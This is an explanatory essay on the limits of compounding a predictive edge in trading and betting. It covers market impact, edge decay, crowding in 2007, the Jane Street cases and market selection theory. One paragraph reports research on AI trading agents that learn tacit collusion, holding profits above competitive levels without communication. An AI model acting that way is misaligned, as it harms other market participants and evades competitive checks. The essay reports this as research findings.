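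His most important improvement was to start from the public odds and correct them with his own model, instead of estimating each horse's chances from scratch. He won about $3 million in the 1990–91 season, and in 1996–97 his team was more than $50 million ahead. From the first of those winning seasons to the last, annual winnings grew by an average of about 74 per cent a year.

Another twenty years at that rate would have brought annual winnings of about $3 trillion. In fact, Benter estimates that his operations have made close to a billion dollars in total, some of which went to partners. The finance professor William Ziemba, who studied the Hong Kong betting teams, thought that a first-rate team could make $100 million in a good season. The size of the betting pools would have stopped the growth even if rivals and the racing authorities had not cut into Benter's profits. People in Hong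 Kong bet about $10 billion a year on horses in the 1990s. The operator took a 17 per cent commission without having to predict anything, which brought in about $1.7 billion a year, more than thirty times what Benter's team won in 1996–97.

Benter responded much as trading firms do, by taking his method to more markets. In the late 1990s he began betting on races in the United States, where betting pools are spread across many tracks, and this became about as lucrative as Hong Kong had been. He also spent three summers working on a baseball model, but it only broke even.

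### Skilled managers with ordinary returns

Medallion's owners keep the fund small and its percentage returns high. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models skilled managers who instead accept all the money investors offer. Managers differ in skill, a fund's costs rise faster than its size, and investors judge skill from past returns. Investors put money into any fund they expect to beat the market, and the fund grows until they no longer expect it to.

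A hypothetical manager can beat the market by 4 percentage points a year before costs. Trading costs take 1 point for every $1 billion in the fund, and the fee is 1 point. At $1 billion, investors beat the market by 2 points, so they add more money. At $3 billion, trading costs and the fee cancel the whole advantage, and the inflow stops. The manager collects $30 million a year in fees instead of $10 million, and the investors earn what they would have earned in an index fund. A manager with an 8-point advantage would end up with $7 billion, and those investors would also earn only the index return.

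The model explains why funds that beat the market in the past seldom keep doing so, even if their managers are skilled. It also means that an outsider cannot judge an edge from percentage returns alone. A brilliant predictor with too much money earns the same percentage return as a mediocre one, but extracts more dollars from the market.

The evidence that size causes lower returns is mixed. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, looked for funds that grew for reasons unrelated to skill. The research firm Morningstar gives funds star ratings, and a tiny difference in past returns can move a fund into a higher category, which attracts a lot of money. If size lowers returns, funds that just made it into the higher category should do worse afterwards than those that just missed it. An earlier version of the study reports little evidence that they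 do. In estimates that allow the effect of size to differ between funds, however, growth does lower returns.

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth argues that Berk and Green's theory mishandles changes in a fund's size that come from its own gains and losses. He explains the flows of money into and out of funds with a different model, in which investors are unsure whether the manager has any skill.

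These doubts matter less for fast traders. A mutual fund that holds shares for a year can spread its purchases over weeks and pays for impact only once or twice, while a fund that replaces its portfolio every week pays about fifty times as often. For short-horizon strategies, direct measurements of impact, such as the Tokyo study, are better evidence than comparisons between mutual funds.

### Raising the limit

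The most obvious way to use more money is to forecast further ahead. The typical price move grows with the square root of the number of days, so a forecaster who is equally skilled at every horizon can predict larger moves over longer horizons, and larger moves justify larger orders. The table applies the capacity formula to the stock in the earlier example, with a skill of 0.05 (the correlation between forecasts and outcomes) at every horizon. As before, it leaves out the spread, fees and the cost of selling.

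| Horizon | Predicted move | Best order | Profit per year | Information ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 0.005% | $6,400 | $11,000 | 16 |
| One day | 0.1% | $2.5 million | $210,000 | 0.8 |
| One week | 0.22% | $12.5 million | $470,000 | 0.35 |
| One quarter | 0.79% | $158 million | $1.7 million | 0.1 |

The one-minute forecaster has by far the steadiest returns and can double a small amount of capital quickly, but earns very little in dollars. The quarterly forecaster earns about 160 times as much, but its returns vary so much that it would take centuries to tell skill from luck in a single stock. In practice, the one-minute forecaster would probably earn nothing, because the predicted move is smaller than a 2-cent spread on a $50 share.

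The best horizon therefore depends on how rich the trader already is. A trader too small to move prices can grow faster by making shorter forecasts, if skill doesn't fall too much. For a trader at capacity, doubling the horizon raises annual profit as long as skill falls by less than about 11 per cent. So a successful short-term trader has a reason to move gradually towards longer forecasts, where chaos and slow feedback matter more. Renaissance's large outside funds and Jane Street's long-term holdings fit this pattern.

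Trading in more markets avoids that problem, because each market has its own volume. Spreading the same money over four equally good stocks instead of one halves the impact. In the daily example, 200 such stocks would earn about $42 million a year before the costs the example leaves out. Medallion's trading profit in 2018 was about 180 times that, so it must have had stronger forecasts, more markets or lower trading costs than in the example. But traders use the largest markets first, so the ones they add later are smaller. A market with a tenth of the volume is worth a tenth as much if the edge is the same, or 80 per cent as much if the edge is twice as large. Each new market also needs its own data, and bets that depend on the same forecasts tend to fail together.

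The remaining way to earn more is better execution. Sato and Kanazawa's results suggest that the square-root law applies to every trader, but the constant c varies between stocks and between traders. Profit is proportional to the inverse square of c, so a firm that reduces c by 10 per cent can earn about 23 per cent more from the same forecasts. This is one reason trading firms work so hard on how they place their orders.

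A trader can wait for sellers instead of buying whatever is on offer, but the price may rise before the order is complete. Hey and colleagues find that the faster a forecast loses its value, the more impact a trader should accept to act on it in time. If the forecast fades as quickly as the impact does, the best strategy is to trade four times as fast as on a lasting forecast. Capital Fund Management's futures orders took two and a half hours on average. The firm could trade that slowly because the price moves it forecast typically took much more than a day.

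## Competition, imitation and rules that wear an edge away

Market impact limits how much a firm can earn from a forecast, even if the forecast never gets worse. But most forecasts do get worse, because other traders find the same pattern, copy it or defend themselves against it. This decline is called edge decay, and it affects small firms as well as large ones.

### How a pattern fades

Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* describes how traders erase a price pattern by trading on it. Suppose a careless seller of a large block of shares usually pushes the price down 1 per cent in a day, and the price then partly recovers. One trader learns to recognise such sellers and buys when the price is down 0.5 per cent. These purchases stop the fall, so the recorded dip is now half as deep. A second trader who notices the smaller dip can buy before the first, when the price is down 0.45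 per cent. Someone who starts looking a year later may find no pattern.

A trader can delay imitation by trading less. In another of Capital Gains' examples, a signal can earn $1 million a year with a 50 per cent chance each year that somebody copies it, or $500,000 a year with a 20 per cent chance. If copying ends the profit, the first approach lasts two years on average and earns $2 million, while the second lasts five years and earns $2.5 million. But the second approach's expected total doesn't exceed the first's until the eighth year. Hiding an edge therefore means giving up early profits, which are the most valuable to a firm that is trying to compound.

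Employees can also take an edge with them when they leave. In April 2024 Jane Street sued the hedge fund firm Millennium and two traders who had left to join it, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) accuses them of taking a secret strategy that Jane Street had been researching since 2018. It also alleges that Schadewald, while still at Jane Street, suggested leaving the strategy's profits out of internal records because such large profits might attract attention.

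Jane Street said that its profits from the strategy fell by half in March 2024 and blamed a competitor using the same method. Schadewald replied that he and Spottiswood could not have cost the firm more than $150 million, since they had made only about $4 million at Millennium by mid-April (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). A copier can cost the original trader more than it earns, because competition between them gives everyone else a better price, but a gap this large would be extreme. According to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024), the defendants' lawyers also said that Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two men left, which would mean that any copying did little lasting damage.

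### How fast new signals have to come

The simplest model of decay assumes that an edge loses the same proportion of its size every year. After t years it is

m(t) = m₀ × e^(−dt),

where m₀ is the original edge and d is the rate of decay. The edge halves every 0.69/d years, so a half-life of three years means a d of 0.23.

Even slow decay in an edge greatly reduces compound growth, because growth under the Kelly criterion depends on the square of the edge. The bettor in the earlier example starts with $1 million and makes 10,000 independent bets a year with an edge of 1.5 per cent. If the edge stays constant, the typical result after ten years is about $77 billion. If the edge halves every three years and the bettor reduces the stakes to match, the typical result is about $11 million, and further betting would add little.

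A trader limited by market impact loses income even faster, because the profit from a signal is proportional to the cube of its edge. If the edge halves every three years, the profit halves every year. The table shows the results for different half-lives, assuming the signals are independent.

| Half-life of the edge | Typical final wealth of the Kelly bettor | Lifetime profit from one signal at capacity | New signals needed each year to keep the profit of 100 fresh ones |
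|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2.3 million | 0.5 times its initial annual profit | 208 |
| 3 years | $11 million | 1.4 times | 69 |
| 10 years | $3.3 billion | 4.8 times | 21 |

A firm at capacity that finds equally good signals at a steady rate therefore ends up with a steady income. To keep its income growing, it has to find signals faster every year, find better ones, or make them last longer.

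### Predictors before and after publication

Firms seldom reveal when they found a signal or how long it lasted. But academic journals date their articles, so researchers can compare a pattern's returns before and after other people could read about it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) made this comparison for 97 predictors of American share returns from 80 studies. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

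These portfolios earned an average of 0.582 per cent a month during the periods that the original studies covered, 0.402 per cent between the end of those periods and publication, and 0.264 per cent after publication. A regression that compares each predictor's later returns with its returns in the original study period estimates declines of 26 per cent before publication and 58 per cent after it.

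The first decline is an upper limit on how much of the original return was luck, because some traders probably knew about the patterns before publication. If luck explains all of that decline, the real edge fell from 74 to 42 per cent of the original return, a drop of 43 per cent. If luck explains none of it, the real edge fell by 58 per cent. By the cube rule, a trader at capacity would have lost between 82 and 93 per cent of the profit.

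Several other findings suggest that traders caused much of this decline. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and short sellers increasingly targeted those with low predicted returns. Returns held up better in shares that are costly or risky to trade. They fell more for predictors that use only prices and trading data, which are the easiest to copy. Renaissance started with this kind of data, which makes Medallion's success more surprising.

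But publication cannot be the whole explanation. Predictors that a computer finds by searching data without a theory lose only slightly more of their returns than published ones, and both keep about half. No journal had published the computer's predictors, so either luck produced a large part of the original returns or traders had run similar searches.

Forecasts of the whole stock market have an even worse record. Amit Goyal, Ivo Welch and Athanasse Zafirov tested 46 variables that earlier research had linked to the market's return above short-term interest rates, and found that many did not hold up, according to UCLA Anderson Review. There is only one market return to predict per period, so these forecasts allow far fewer independent bets than forecasts of individual shares, and it takes much longer to tell skill from luck.

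Copying also makes signals less independent. The average correlation between McLean and Pontiff's 97 portfolios was only 0.033, but by the earlier formula that makes them equivalent to about 23 independent bets. After a predictor was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones, probably because the same traders had started using all the published ones.

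### The losses of August 2007

When many traders hold the same positions, their trades move prices against one another. This effect, called crowding, probably caused the record losses that some of the most successful equity hedge funds in history reported from 6 to 9 August 2007. The losses were worst at quantitative funds that balanced purchases with short sales so that moves in the whole market would not affect them.

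Because the funds kept their positions secret, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple strategy that such funds might have used. The strategy buys shares that have recently done badly and sells short those that have done well, betting on a partial reversal. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, its returns had fallen steadily since 1995 as hedge funds grew, and Khandani and Lo suspected that rising leverage had added to the danger. Borrowing more is a natural response to a shrinking edge because it keeps up the return on a fund's own capital.

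Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses began when at least one large fund or trading desk sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps because lenders demanded more collateral. Suppose a similar fund holds $4 of shares and has sold another $4 short for each dollar of its own capital. If the first seller's trades move every position 2 per cent against this fund, it loses 16 cents of each dollar of capital. To return to its previous leverage, it has to close 16 per cent of its positions, which pushes prices further against everyone else who holds them. With a quarter of the leverage, it would have to close only 4 per cent.

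In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions to estimate when the selling happened. They found signs of a short episode on 1 August, from 10.45 to 11.30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market makers also temporarily withdrew capital, which left fewer traders to absorb the sales.

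The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is largely circumstantial, because it comes from simulated portfolios and not the funds' own records. But crowding explains why so many funds that were hedged against the market lost money in the same few days. It also means that a fund with good forecasts can still lose heavily if its rivals have made the same forecasts and one of them needs cash.

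### AI traders that learn from prices

AI could make crowding worse if many traders use systems that learn the same thing. Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *The Limits of AI Trading*, using a theoretical market with one asset whose value changes at random each round. Each human trader receives a private signal, a noisy hint about the value. The AI traders receive no signal and learn from prices by trial and error. They try different rules for how much to buy at each price, and more often use the rules that have earned more money. Other traders buy and sell at random, as in Kyle's model.

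The AI traders start with different rules and settings, but under the model's conditions they all converge on the same strategy, which is the best one for a trader with no private information. They estimate the asset's value from its price and trade in proportion to the gap between the estimate and the price.

Each AI trader is too small to affect the price, but together they narrow the gap. Once there are many of them, doubling their number roughly halves the gap. Each then trades half as much at half the margin, so its profit falls to about a quarter. As their number grows without limit, each trader's average profit falls to zero, the same as the market makers' in Kyle's model.

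The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders. They combine their private signals with what they can infer from the price. They also expect the AI traders to learn from the price, so they trade less aggressively than their signals would otherwise justify, and the price therefore reveals less of what they know.

Even naive humans, who use their own signals but ignore the information in the price, often beat the AI traders. They are sure to do so when

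σz > ψσv / 2γ,

where σz is the typical size of random trading, ψ the number of human traders, σv the uncertainty about the asset's value and γ the cost of trading. Above that level, random trades hide too much of what the humans know. The AI traders beat the naive humans only when there is little random trading and the private signals are of middling quality. With very good signals, the humans don't need the price. With very bad ones, the price contains too little information for the AI traders to learn from.

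The most important assumption is that the AI traders have no private information. Dou and colleagues chose it to isolate what a system can gain from learning alone, and for the same reason they gave no AI trader the power to move prices. But an adviser that extracts more from company reports than anyone else effectively has private information, even if the reports are public, and so does a firm with cleaner data than its rivals. The results therefore apply to an AI system that anyone could copy, and are much weaker evidence about one with an edge of its own.

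Informed AI traders may even compete less than humans would. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated AI speculators that received private signals and learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. In slides for a central bankers' conference, Goldstein (2026) explains that they do this by trading less aggressively against each other, and adds that data on such behaviour in real markets are hard to get. If real systems behave the same way, a few firms with good private information could keep an edge longer than ordinary competition would allow.

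### Customers who win too often

A bookmaker knows who is on the other side of each bet, which traders on an exchange usually don't, and it loses money to customers who predict better than its odds. Bookmakers often respond by limiting how much a winning customer can bet. Someone with a 5 per cent edge betting £1,000 at a time expects to make £50 a bet. With a £5 limit, they expect to make 25 pence. The operator of a betting pool, such as the one Bill Benter bet into in Hong Kong, has less reason to limit winners because it takes the same commission whoever wins.

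Dealers who trade directly with clients can protect themselves by quoting worse prices to the well-informed ones. In the earlier market-making example, a dealer who recognised the informed buyer could quote that buyer $50.06 and still offer everyone else $50.02.

Exclusion of this kind is a particular problem for anyone who relies on many small bets, because the bookmaker can use the same long record as the bettor to confirm that the edge is real.

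### Jane Street in India

A regulator can shut a firm out of a whole market. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred four Jane Street companies from trading in the country and said it would seize 48.4 billion rupees, or about $570 million, in alleged unlawful gains. According to Fortune (2025), Jane Street had made $4.3 billion there in just over two years.

According to NSE's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), the regulator began its inquiry after reading press reports about Jane Street's lawsuit against Millennium. Jane Street had sued to stop Millennium from copying its strategy, and the lawsuit drew the regulator's attention to that strategy.

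SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, Jane Street's most profitable day in options on an index of Indian bank shares. In the morning, the firm bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the banks' shares and of futures on them, accounting for 15 to 25 per cent of trading in most of the shares. At the same time, it used options to build a bet against the index equivalent to 321 billion rupees. Later that day, it sold almost all the shares and futures. SEBI alleges that the purchases propped up the index while Jane Street was betting against it, and that the sales then pushed the index down.

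The bet against the index was 7.3 times as large as the purchases. A 1 per cent fall would have gained the firm about seven times as much on the options as it lost on the shares and futures. If SEBI is right, Jane Street used market impact, normally a cost, to produce the price movement it was betting on, and the resulting profit is not evidence of an edge in prediction.

Jane Street denies manipulating the market. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the shares in the index rose while the firm was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argues that earlier reviews by the exchange and the regulator found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

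The ban ended within three weeks, once Jane Street had put the disputed money into an escrow account. NSE's *SEBI directions in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) lists the remaining conditions, which include close monitoring by the exchanges and a prohibition on the trading patterns described in the order. As of October 2026, Jane Street had not resumed trading in India.

The legal dispute has moved slowly. Jane Street asked the tribunal to make SEBI hand over more trading records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that it had already provided everything it had relied on and was still investigating. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its order on the request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). At that point nobody had ruled on whether the firm manipulated the index.

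The order states that trading profits alone are no sign of illegality, and the alleged unlawful gains equal only about 13 per cent of what Jane Street made in India between January 2023 and March 2025. But the firm has also lost access to its other trading there, which had earned well over $1 billion a year. Traders who need a regulator's permission can therefore lose profitable strategies that the regulator hasn't challenged, along with those it has.

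### How a few firms have stayed ahead

Despite these pressures, Medallion has made money for more than three decades, and Jane Street has grown from a handful of people in 1999 to one of the most profitable trading firms in the world. Secrecy partly explains this. An outsider who sees a few of Medallion's thousands of small trades learns very little about the signals behind them, and Jane Street claims that a competitor could not have worked out its strategy in India from market data alone.

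Large firms also have data that rivals cannot buy. A firm's records of its own orders may be harder to replace than the old prices that Renaissance spent years collecting and cleaning. These records show what happened to the price each time the firm traded, which helps it decide how much to trade and how fast. A new firm can get the same information only by trading and losing money on its mistakes.

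Constant research matters most, because it replaces signals that decay. Jane Street says the team behind its Indian strategy grew from five people to about 25, drew on market models that dozens of colleagues had developed over more than a decade, and made expensive experimental trades to learn how the market behaved. The firm had a reason to stress these costs in a lawsuit about theft, but if its account is accurate, they would explain why no competitor had found the strategy first.

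A successful firm can spend its profits on more researchers, better data and more experiments, which lets it find signals faster. This may be a better argument for the compounding thesis than reinvesting profits in the same trades, which market impact soon limits. But rivals can do the same, and the more signals they find, the faster everyone's edges decay.

Medallion's annual trading profit has grown only slowly, so its research seems to have done little more than make up for decay, at least in a fund of fixed size. Jane Street's trading revenue has grown much faster, from just over $7 billion in the first nine months of 2023 (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) to $39.6 billion in 2025. Gains on long-term holdings account for some of that growth, but if even half of the increase came from trading, Jane Street has recently been finding new edges faster than it loses old ones.

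## Whether the best predictor ends up with all the wealth

Competition can erode predictive advantages, but according to the market selection hypothesis, it also moves wealth over time to the traders with the most accurate beliefs, because they win money from everyone else. If this is true, a trader with even a very small advantage in prediction should eventually hold all the wealth. Economists have proved versions of the hypothesis, but the proofs rely on assumptions that real markets only partly satisfy.

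### From an analogy with evolution to a theorem

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the idea to Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that firms survive by making profits, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. Survivors only have to beat their actual competitors, as in a race where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied it to investors, reasoning that those who forecast prices better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would have more and more influence on prices.

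Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, those who follow the Kelly criterion with correct beliefs end up with all the wealth. But if nobody follows the criterion, the most accurate predictors may not win. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that among equally patient traders, the accurate ones drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to a wide class of complete markets, where people can bet on every possible outcome, and showed that only patience and beliefs determine who survives in them.

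### Two traders and a coin

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates the theorem with a market with two outcomes, like a coin toss. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability q. Before each toss, traders divide all their wealth between tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails. To make their wealth grow as fast as possible, they should bet a share of it on heads equal to the probability they assign to heads.

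One trader believes that the probability of heads is a, and the other believes it is b. If the coin lands heads, the first trader's wealth is multiplied by a divided by the ticket price, and the second's by b divided by the same price. The price cancels out of the ratio between them, so heads multiplies the ratio by a/b and tails multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − b). The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows by an average per toss of

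q ln(a/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Relative entropy measures how far a belief is from the truth. For belief a it is

D(a) = q ln(q/a) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)),

which is zero if the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise. Subtracting D(a) from D(b) gives the growth rate above. The wealth ratio of two traders therefore changes at the difference between their relative entropies.

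If the true chance is 55 per cent, and one trader believes it is 55 per cent while the other believes it is 50 per cent, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's grows by about 0.5 per cent per toss. An accurate trader who starts with a thousandth of the other's wealth typically has as much as the other after about 1,380 tosses. The table shows how much longer this takes when the traders' beliefs are closer together.

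| True chance, and first trader's belief | Second trader's belief | Growth of the ratio per toss | Tosses to draw level from a thousandth | Years, at 10,000 tosses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.50% | 1,380 | 0.14 |
| 55% | 54% | 0.020% | 34,300 | 3.4 |
| 50.75% | 50% | 0.011% | 61,400 | 6.1 |
| 50.75% | 50.5% | 0.0013% | 550,000 | 55 |

Relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error, so a rival who is half as wrong takes about four times as long to overtake. Because of luck, the accurate trader in the first row has only about an even chance of being ahead after 1,380 tosses, and needs about 3,850 for a 98 per cent chance.

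The price of a heads ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. In the first row it starts close to 50 cents, reaches 52.5 cents when the traders are equally rich, and then approaches 55 cents. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares change by the same formula a statistician uses to update the probabilities of rival theories. They also find that selection cannot make the market more accurate than its best trader. If the true chance is 55 per cent and the most accurate trader believes it is 54, the price settles at 54 cents instead of 55.

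### Learning the odds

Real traders have to learn the odds as they go. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare ways of learning by their regret. A trader's regret is the gap between the logarithm of their wealth and what it would have been under the best fixed division of their money, chosen with hindsight. The difference between two traders' regrets equals the logarithm of their wealth ratio, plus a constant that depends on their starting wealth. A trader therefore survives only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

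Even a trader who knows the true odds has some regret, because a coin rarely lands heads exactly as often as expected. For a coin, this regret averages about one half and doesn't grow with the number of tosses.

A Bayesian trader starts with a list of possible odds and gives more weight to those that fit the results. If the list contains the true odds, the trader survives. With ten candidates weighted equally at the start, the trader's wealth is the average of what they would have had by using each candidate throughout, so it is always at least a tenth of what they would have had by using the true odds.

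A more cautious trader might treat every probability between 0 and 1 as possible. This trader's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, so regret per toss shrinks towards zero, which computer scientists usually count as success. But if someone else in the market knows the odds, the cautious trader's share of the wealth also shrinks towards zero. The ratio of the informed trader's wealth to the cautious trader's grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so it is typically ten times as large after a million tosses as after 10,000.

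A Bayesian whose list leaves out the true chance does much worse. Their beliefs settle on the closest figure on the list, their regret grows in proportion to the number of tosses, and they eventually lose everything to the cautious trader. Easley and colleagues simulated a market in which the true chance was 70 per cent and the closest figure on a Bayesian's list was 80. The rival learned more slowly but had 70 per cent among its options. The Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, but the rival held almost all of it in the second half of a million-round run.

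An adviser with a slightly wrong model can therefore lead for a long time before a slower but more open-minded rival overtakes it. Easley and colleagues suggest starting with the Bayesian method, tracking how a more robust method would have done, and switching permanently to the robust method if the Bayesian one falls too far behind.

### Saving and caution

The coin example assumes that both traders reinvest everything. If they spend some of their wealth, the outcome depends on both each trader's relative entropy and the share of wealth they reinvest. In the third row of the table, the accurate trader's rival believes the coin is fair. Suppose that rival spends nothing. If the two bet once per trading day, the accurate trader falls behind if they spend more than about 2.8 per cent of their wealth a year. At 10,000 bets a year, they could spend about two thirds of their wealth every year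 and still keep up. Frequent betting therefore makes thrift much less important, as long as the bets can grow with the trader's wealth.

Owners may have good reasons to take money out of a firm, even when this lowers its chance of surviving. In their 2007 survey, Blume and Easley describe Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's result that a firm maximising the expected value of payments to its owners keeps only a limited amount of its earnings. A long enough run of losses can therefore bankrupt it.

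Traders who bet less than the Kelly amount can also lose to people with worse beliefs. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) studies a growing economy with one stock and two equally cautious traders, who consume their wealth only at the end. One knows the true growth rate of the stock's dividend and the other is wrong about it. If both follow the Kelly criterion, the mistaken trader's fraction of total wealth shrinks toward zero. If both are more cautious than that and the mistaken trader is moderately optimistic, the accurate trader's fraction shrinks toward zero instead. Caution makes the accurate trader hold less of the stock than would grow their wealth fastest, while the other trader's optimism partly offsets the same caution.

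If traders are as cautious as half-Kelly bettors and the dividend has a volatility of 15 per cent a year, the optimist can overestimate annual growth by as much as 4.5 percentage points and still win. Practitioners often recommend betting less than the full Kelly amount, so this is a serious exception to the claim that the more accurate trader wins.

A later paper, *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009), allows traders to consume along the way. The more accurate trader then wins if the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, or if there is a limit to how reluctant traders are to risk a given fraction of their wealth. If neither limit holds, traders can become so cautious as they get richer that even large disagreements hardly change what each ends up with, and the less accurate trader can keep a lasting share of the wealth.

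Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds that only one trader survives even when traders differ in caution, habits and learning. But the survivor may wrongly dismiss a useful public signal as noise, if the competing trader trusts it far too much.

### Bets that nobody can make

The theorem can also fail when markets are incomplete. Suppose optimists push the price of a share far above its value. In a complete market, an accurate trader could bet directly against each outcome the optimists overrate. Without those bets, the accurate trader may see so little worth buying that it makes sense to save less. Blume and Easley show that accurate traders' share of wealth can shrink toward zero in this way, even though each of their decisions is sensible.

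Even a trader who has lost nearly everything can still affect prices, so a trader who holds nearly all the wealth in a market does not necessarily control its prices. In an example by Kogan and colleagues, a share is worth 0.50 when everyone has the same beliefs. A trader with almost no money then buys most of what the economy will produce in the rare cases where the share pays almost nothing. Other people badly want protection against those cases, so even a small purchase makes that protection much more expensive, and the share's price falls to about 0.25.

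### Changing odds and new traders

A long winning record can be a handicap if the odds change. Suppose a Bayesian trader believes a coin's chance of heads is either 55 or 45 per cent. After 1,000 tosses at 55 per cent, the trader is almost certain that the chance is 55 per cent. If it then falls to 45 per cent, it typically takes another 1,000 tosses before the two possibilities look equally likely again. By then, the trader has about one 260-millionth of the wealth of an otherwise identical trader who noticed the change at once.

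Easley and colleagues propose adding a small amount to the weight of every candidate after each toss, so that none is treated as almost impossible. The amount shrinks over time, so it does little harm if the odds never change. If they do change, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses. The method helps only if the new odds were already among the candidates, which a trading firm can't count on when its rivals invent new strategies.

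The theorems also assume that the same traders compete forever. Over shorter periods, the richest may have made large bets and been lucky. Suppose heads has a true chance of 55 per cent and tickets cost 50 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 65 per cent earns more on average than one who believes it is 55 per cent, but bets too much and typically loses about 1.6 per cent of their wealth per toss. Yet if the coin lands heads 15 times in 20, this trader's wealth grows 8.6-fold, while the accurate trader's grows 2.5-fold.

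*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) simulates a million people with equal incomes who bet every week for 300 years on an event whose probability depends on public opinion. People live for another 50 years on average, so they die before accuracy pays, and newcomers with random beliefs replace them. Beliefs never converge, and the richest people are those whose bold bets succeeded. The median person has 39 per cent as much wealth as someone who never bets, while the richest one in a thousand have at least 50 times as much. Prices are often within 1 per cent of the true probability but are sometimes off by more than 15 per cent.

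This is good evidence that great wealth isn't necessarily a sign of good prediction. It is weaker evidence that a lasting edge wouldn't lead to great wealth, because nobody in the model has one. A limited lifetime also matters less when people bet more often. The accurate trader in the third row of the table would need almost 1,200 years to catch up by betting once a week, but only about six years at 10,000 bets a year. A firm can also outlive its founders, as Renaissance has.

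### Whose money there is to win

Most of these models assume that traders are price-takers, meaning they ignore the effect of their own orders on prices. Leoni's *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* drops this assumption for one trader, who is large enough to move prices and takes advantage of it. If markets are complete and the other traders' preferences meet some standard conditions, a large trader who is as patient as the others but less accurate than the market still vanishes.

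The coin market makes it unusually easy for a good predictor to keep growing. Everyone in it stakes all their wealth on every toss, so the accurate trader can always find bets in proportion to their own wealth. The price reaches that trader's belief only when they own nearly everything. In a real market, a firm's own trades can move prices enough to use up its profitable opportunities while it is still a small part of the economy.

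Rivals can also stop betting on their own opinions. Suppose heads tickets cost 52 cents and tails tickets cost 48 cents, and a trader puts 52 per cent of their wealth on heads and 48 per cent on tails. The trader gets back what they put in, whichever way the coin lands. Anyone who copies the market price like this keeps their wealth forever, without knowing anything about the coin. If such people own 90 per cent of the wealth, the best predictor can end up with at most the other 10 per cent. Investors in index funds do something similar by holding shares in proportion to their market value, although they still pay trading costs and fees.

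The theorems therefore support a limited version of the compounding thesis. In a closed betting market, someone with a tiny but lasting edge can slowly win all the wealth, as long as the others keep betting on less accurate beliefs and having more wealth brings no penalty.

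## How far ahead a repeated decision needs to look

A Kelly bettor in the coin market never needs to think past the next toss, because a bet changes how much money the bettor has but not which bets will be available later. Most decisions do affect later options. A company that spends its cash this year can't spend it next year, and a driver who gets too close to the car in front has less room to brake. In those cases, whether short-term prediction is enough depends on how long the effects of a decision last and whether later decisions can correct them.

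### Planning a few steps, then planning again

Engineers have a standard method for making repeated decisions with short forecasts, called receding-horizon control or model predictive control. They use it in chemical plants, power systems and robots. At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It measures the current state of the system.
2. It forecasts what will happen over the next few steps.
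3. It works out the best sequence of actions for those steps.
4. It takes only the first action and discards the rest of the plan.
5. It starts again with a new measurement and a forecast that reaches one step further.

In *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) calculated how much a controller with a limited forecast loses by not seeing further ahead. They studied linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and assumed that the forecasts are exact and the controller can always bring the system back under control. They proved that the benefit of seeing one more step ahead shrinks exponentially as the forecast gets longer.

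A boat that drifts sideways is a simple example. It is x metres off course, the helmsman corrects by u metres, and the wind pushes it by w metres, so its next position is x + u + w. Each step costs x² + u², which penalises both being off course and steering hard. The best correction is

u = −0.618 × (x + w₀ + 0.382w₁ + 0.382²w₂ + …),

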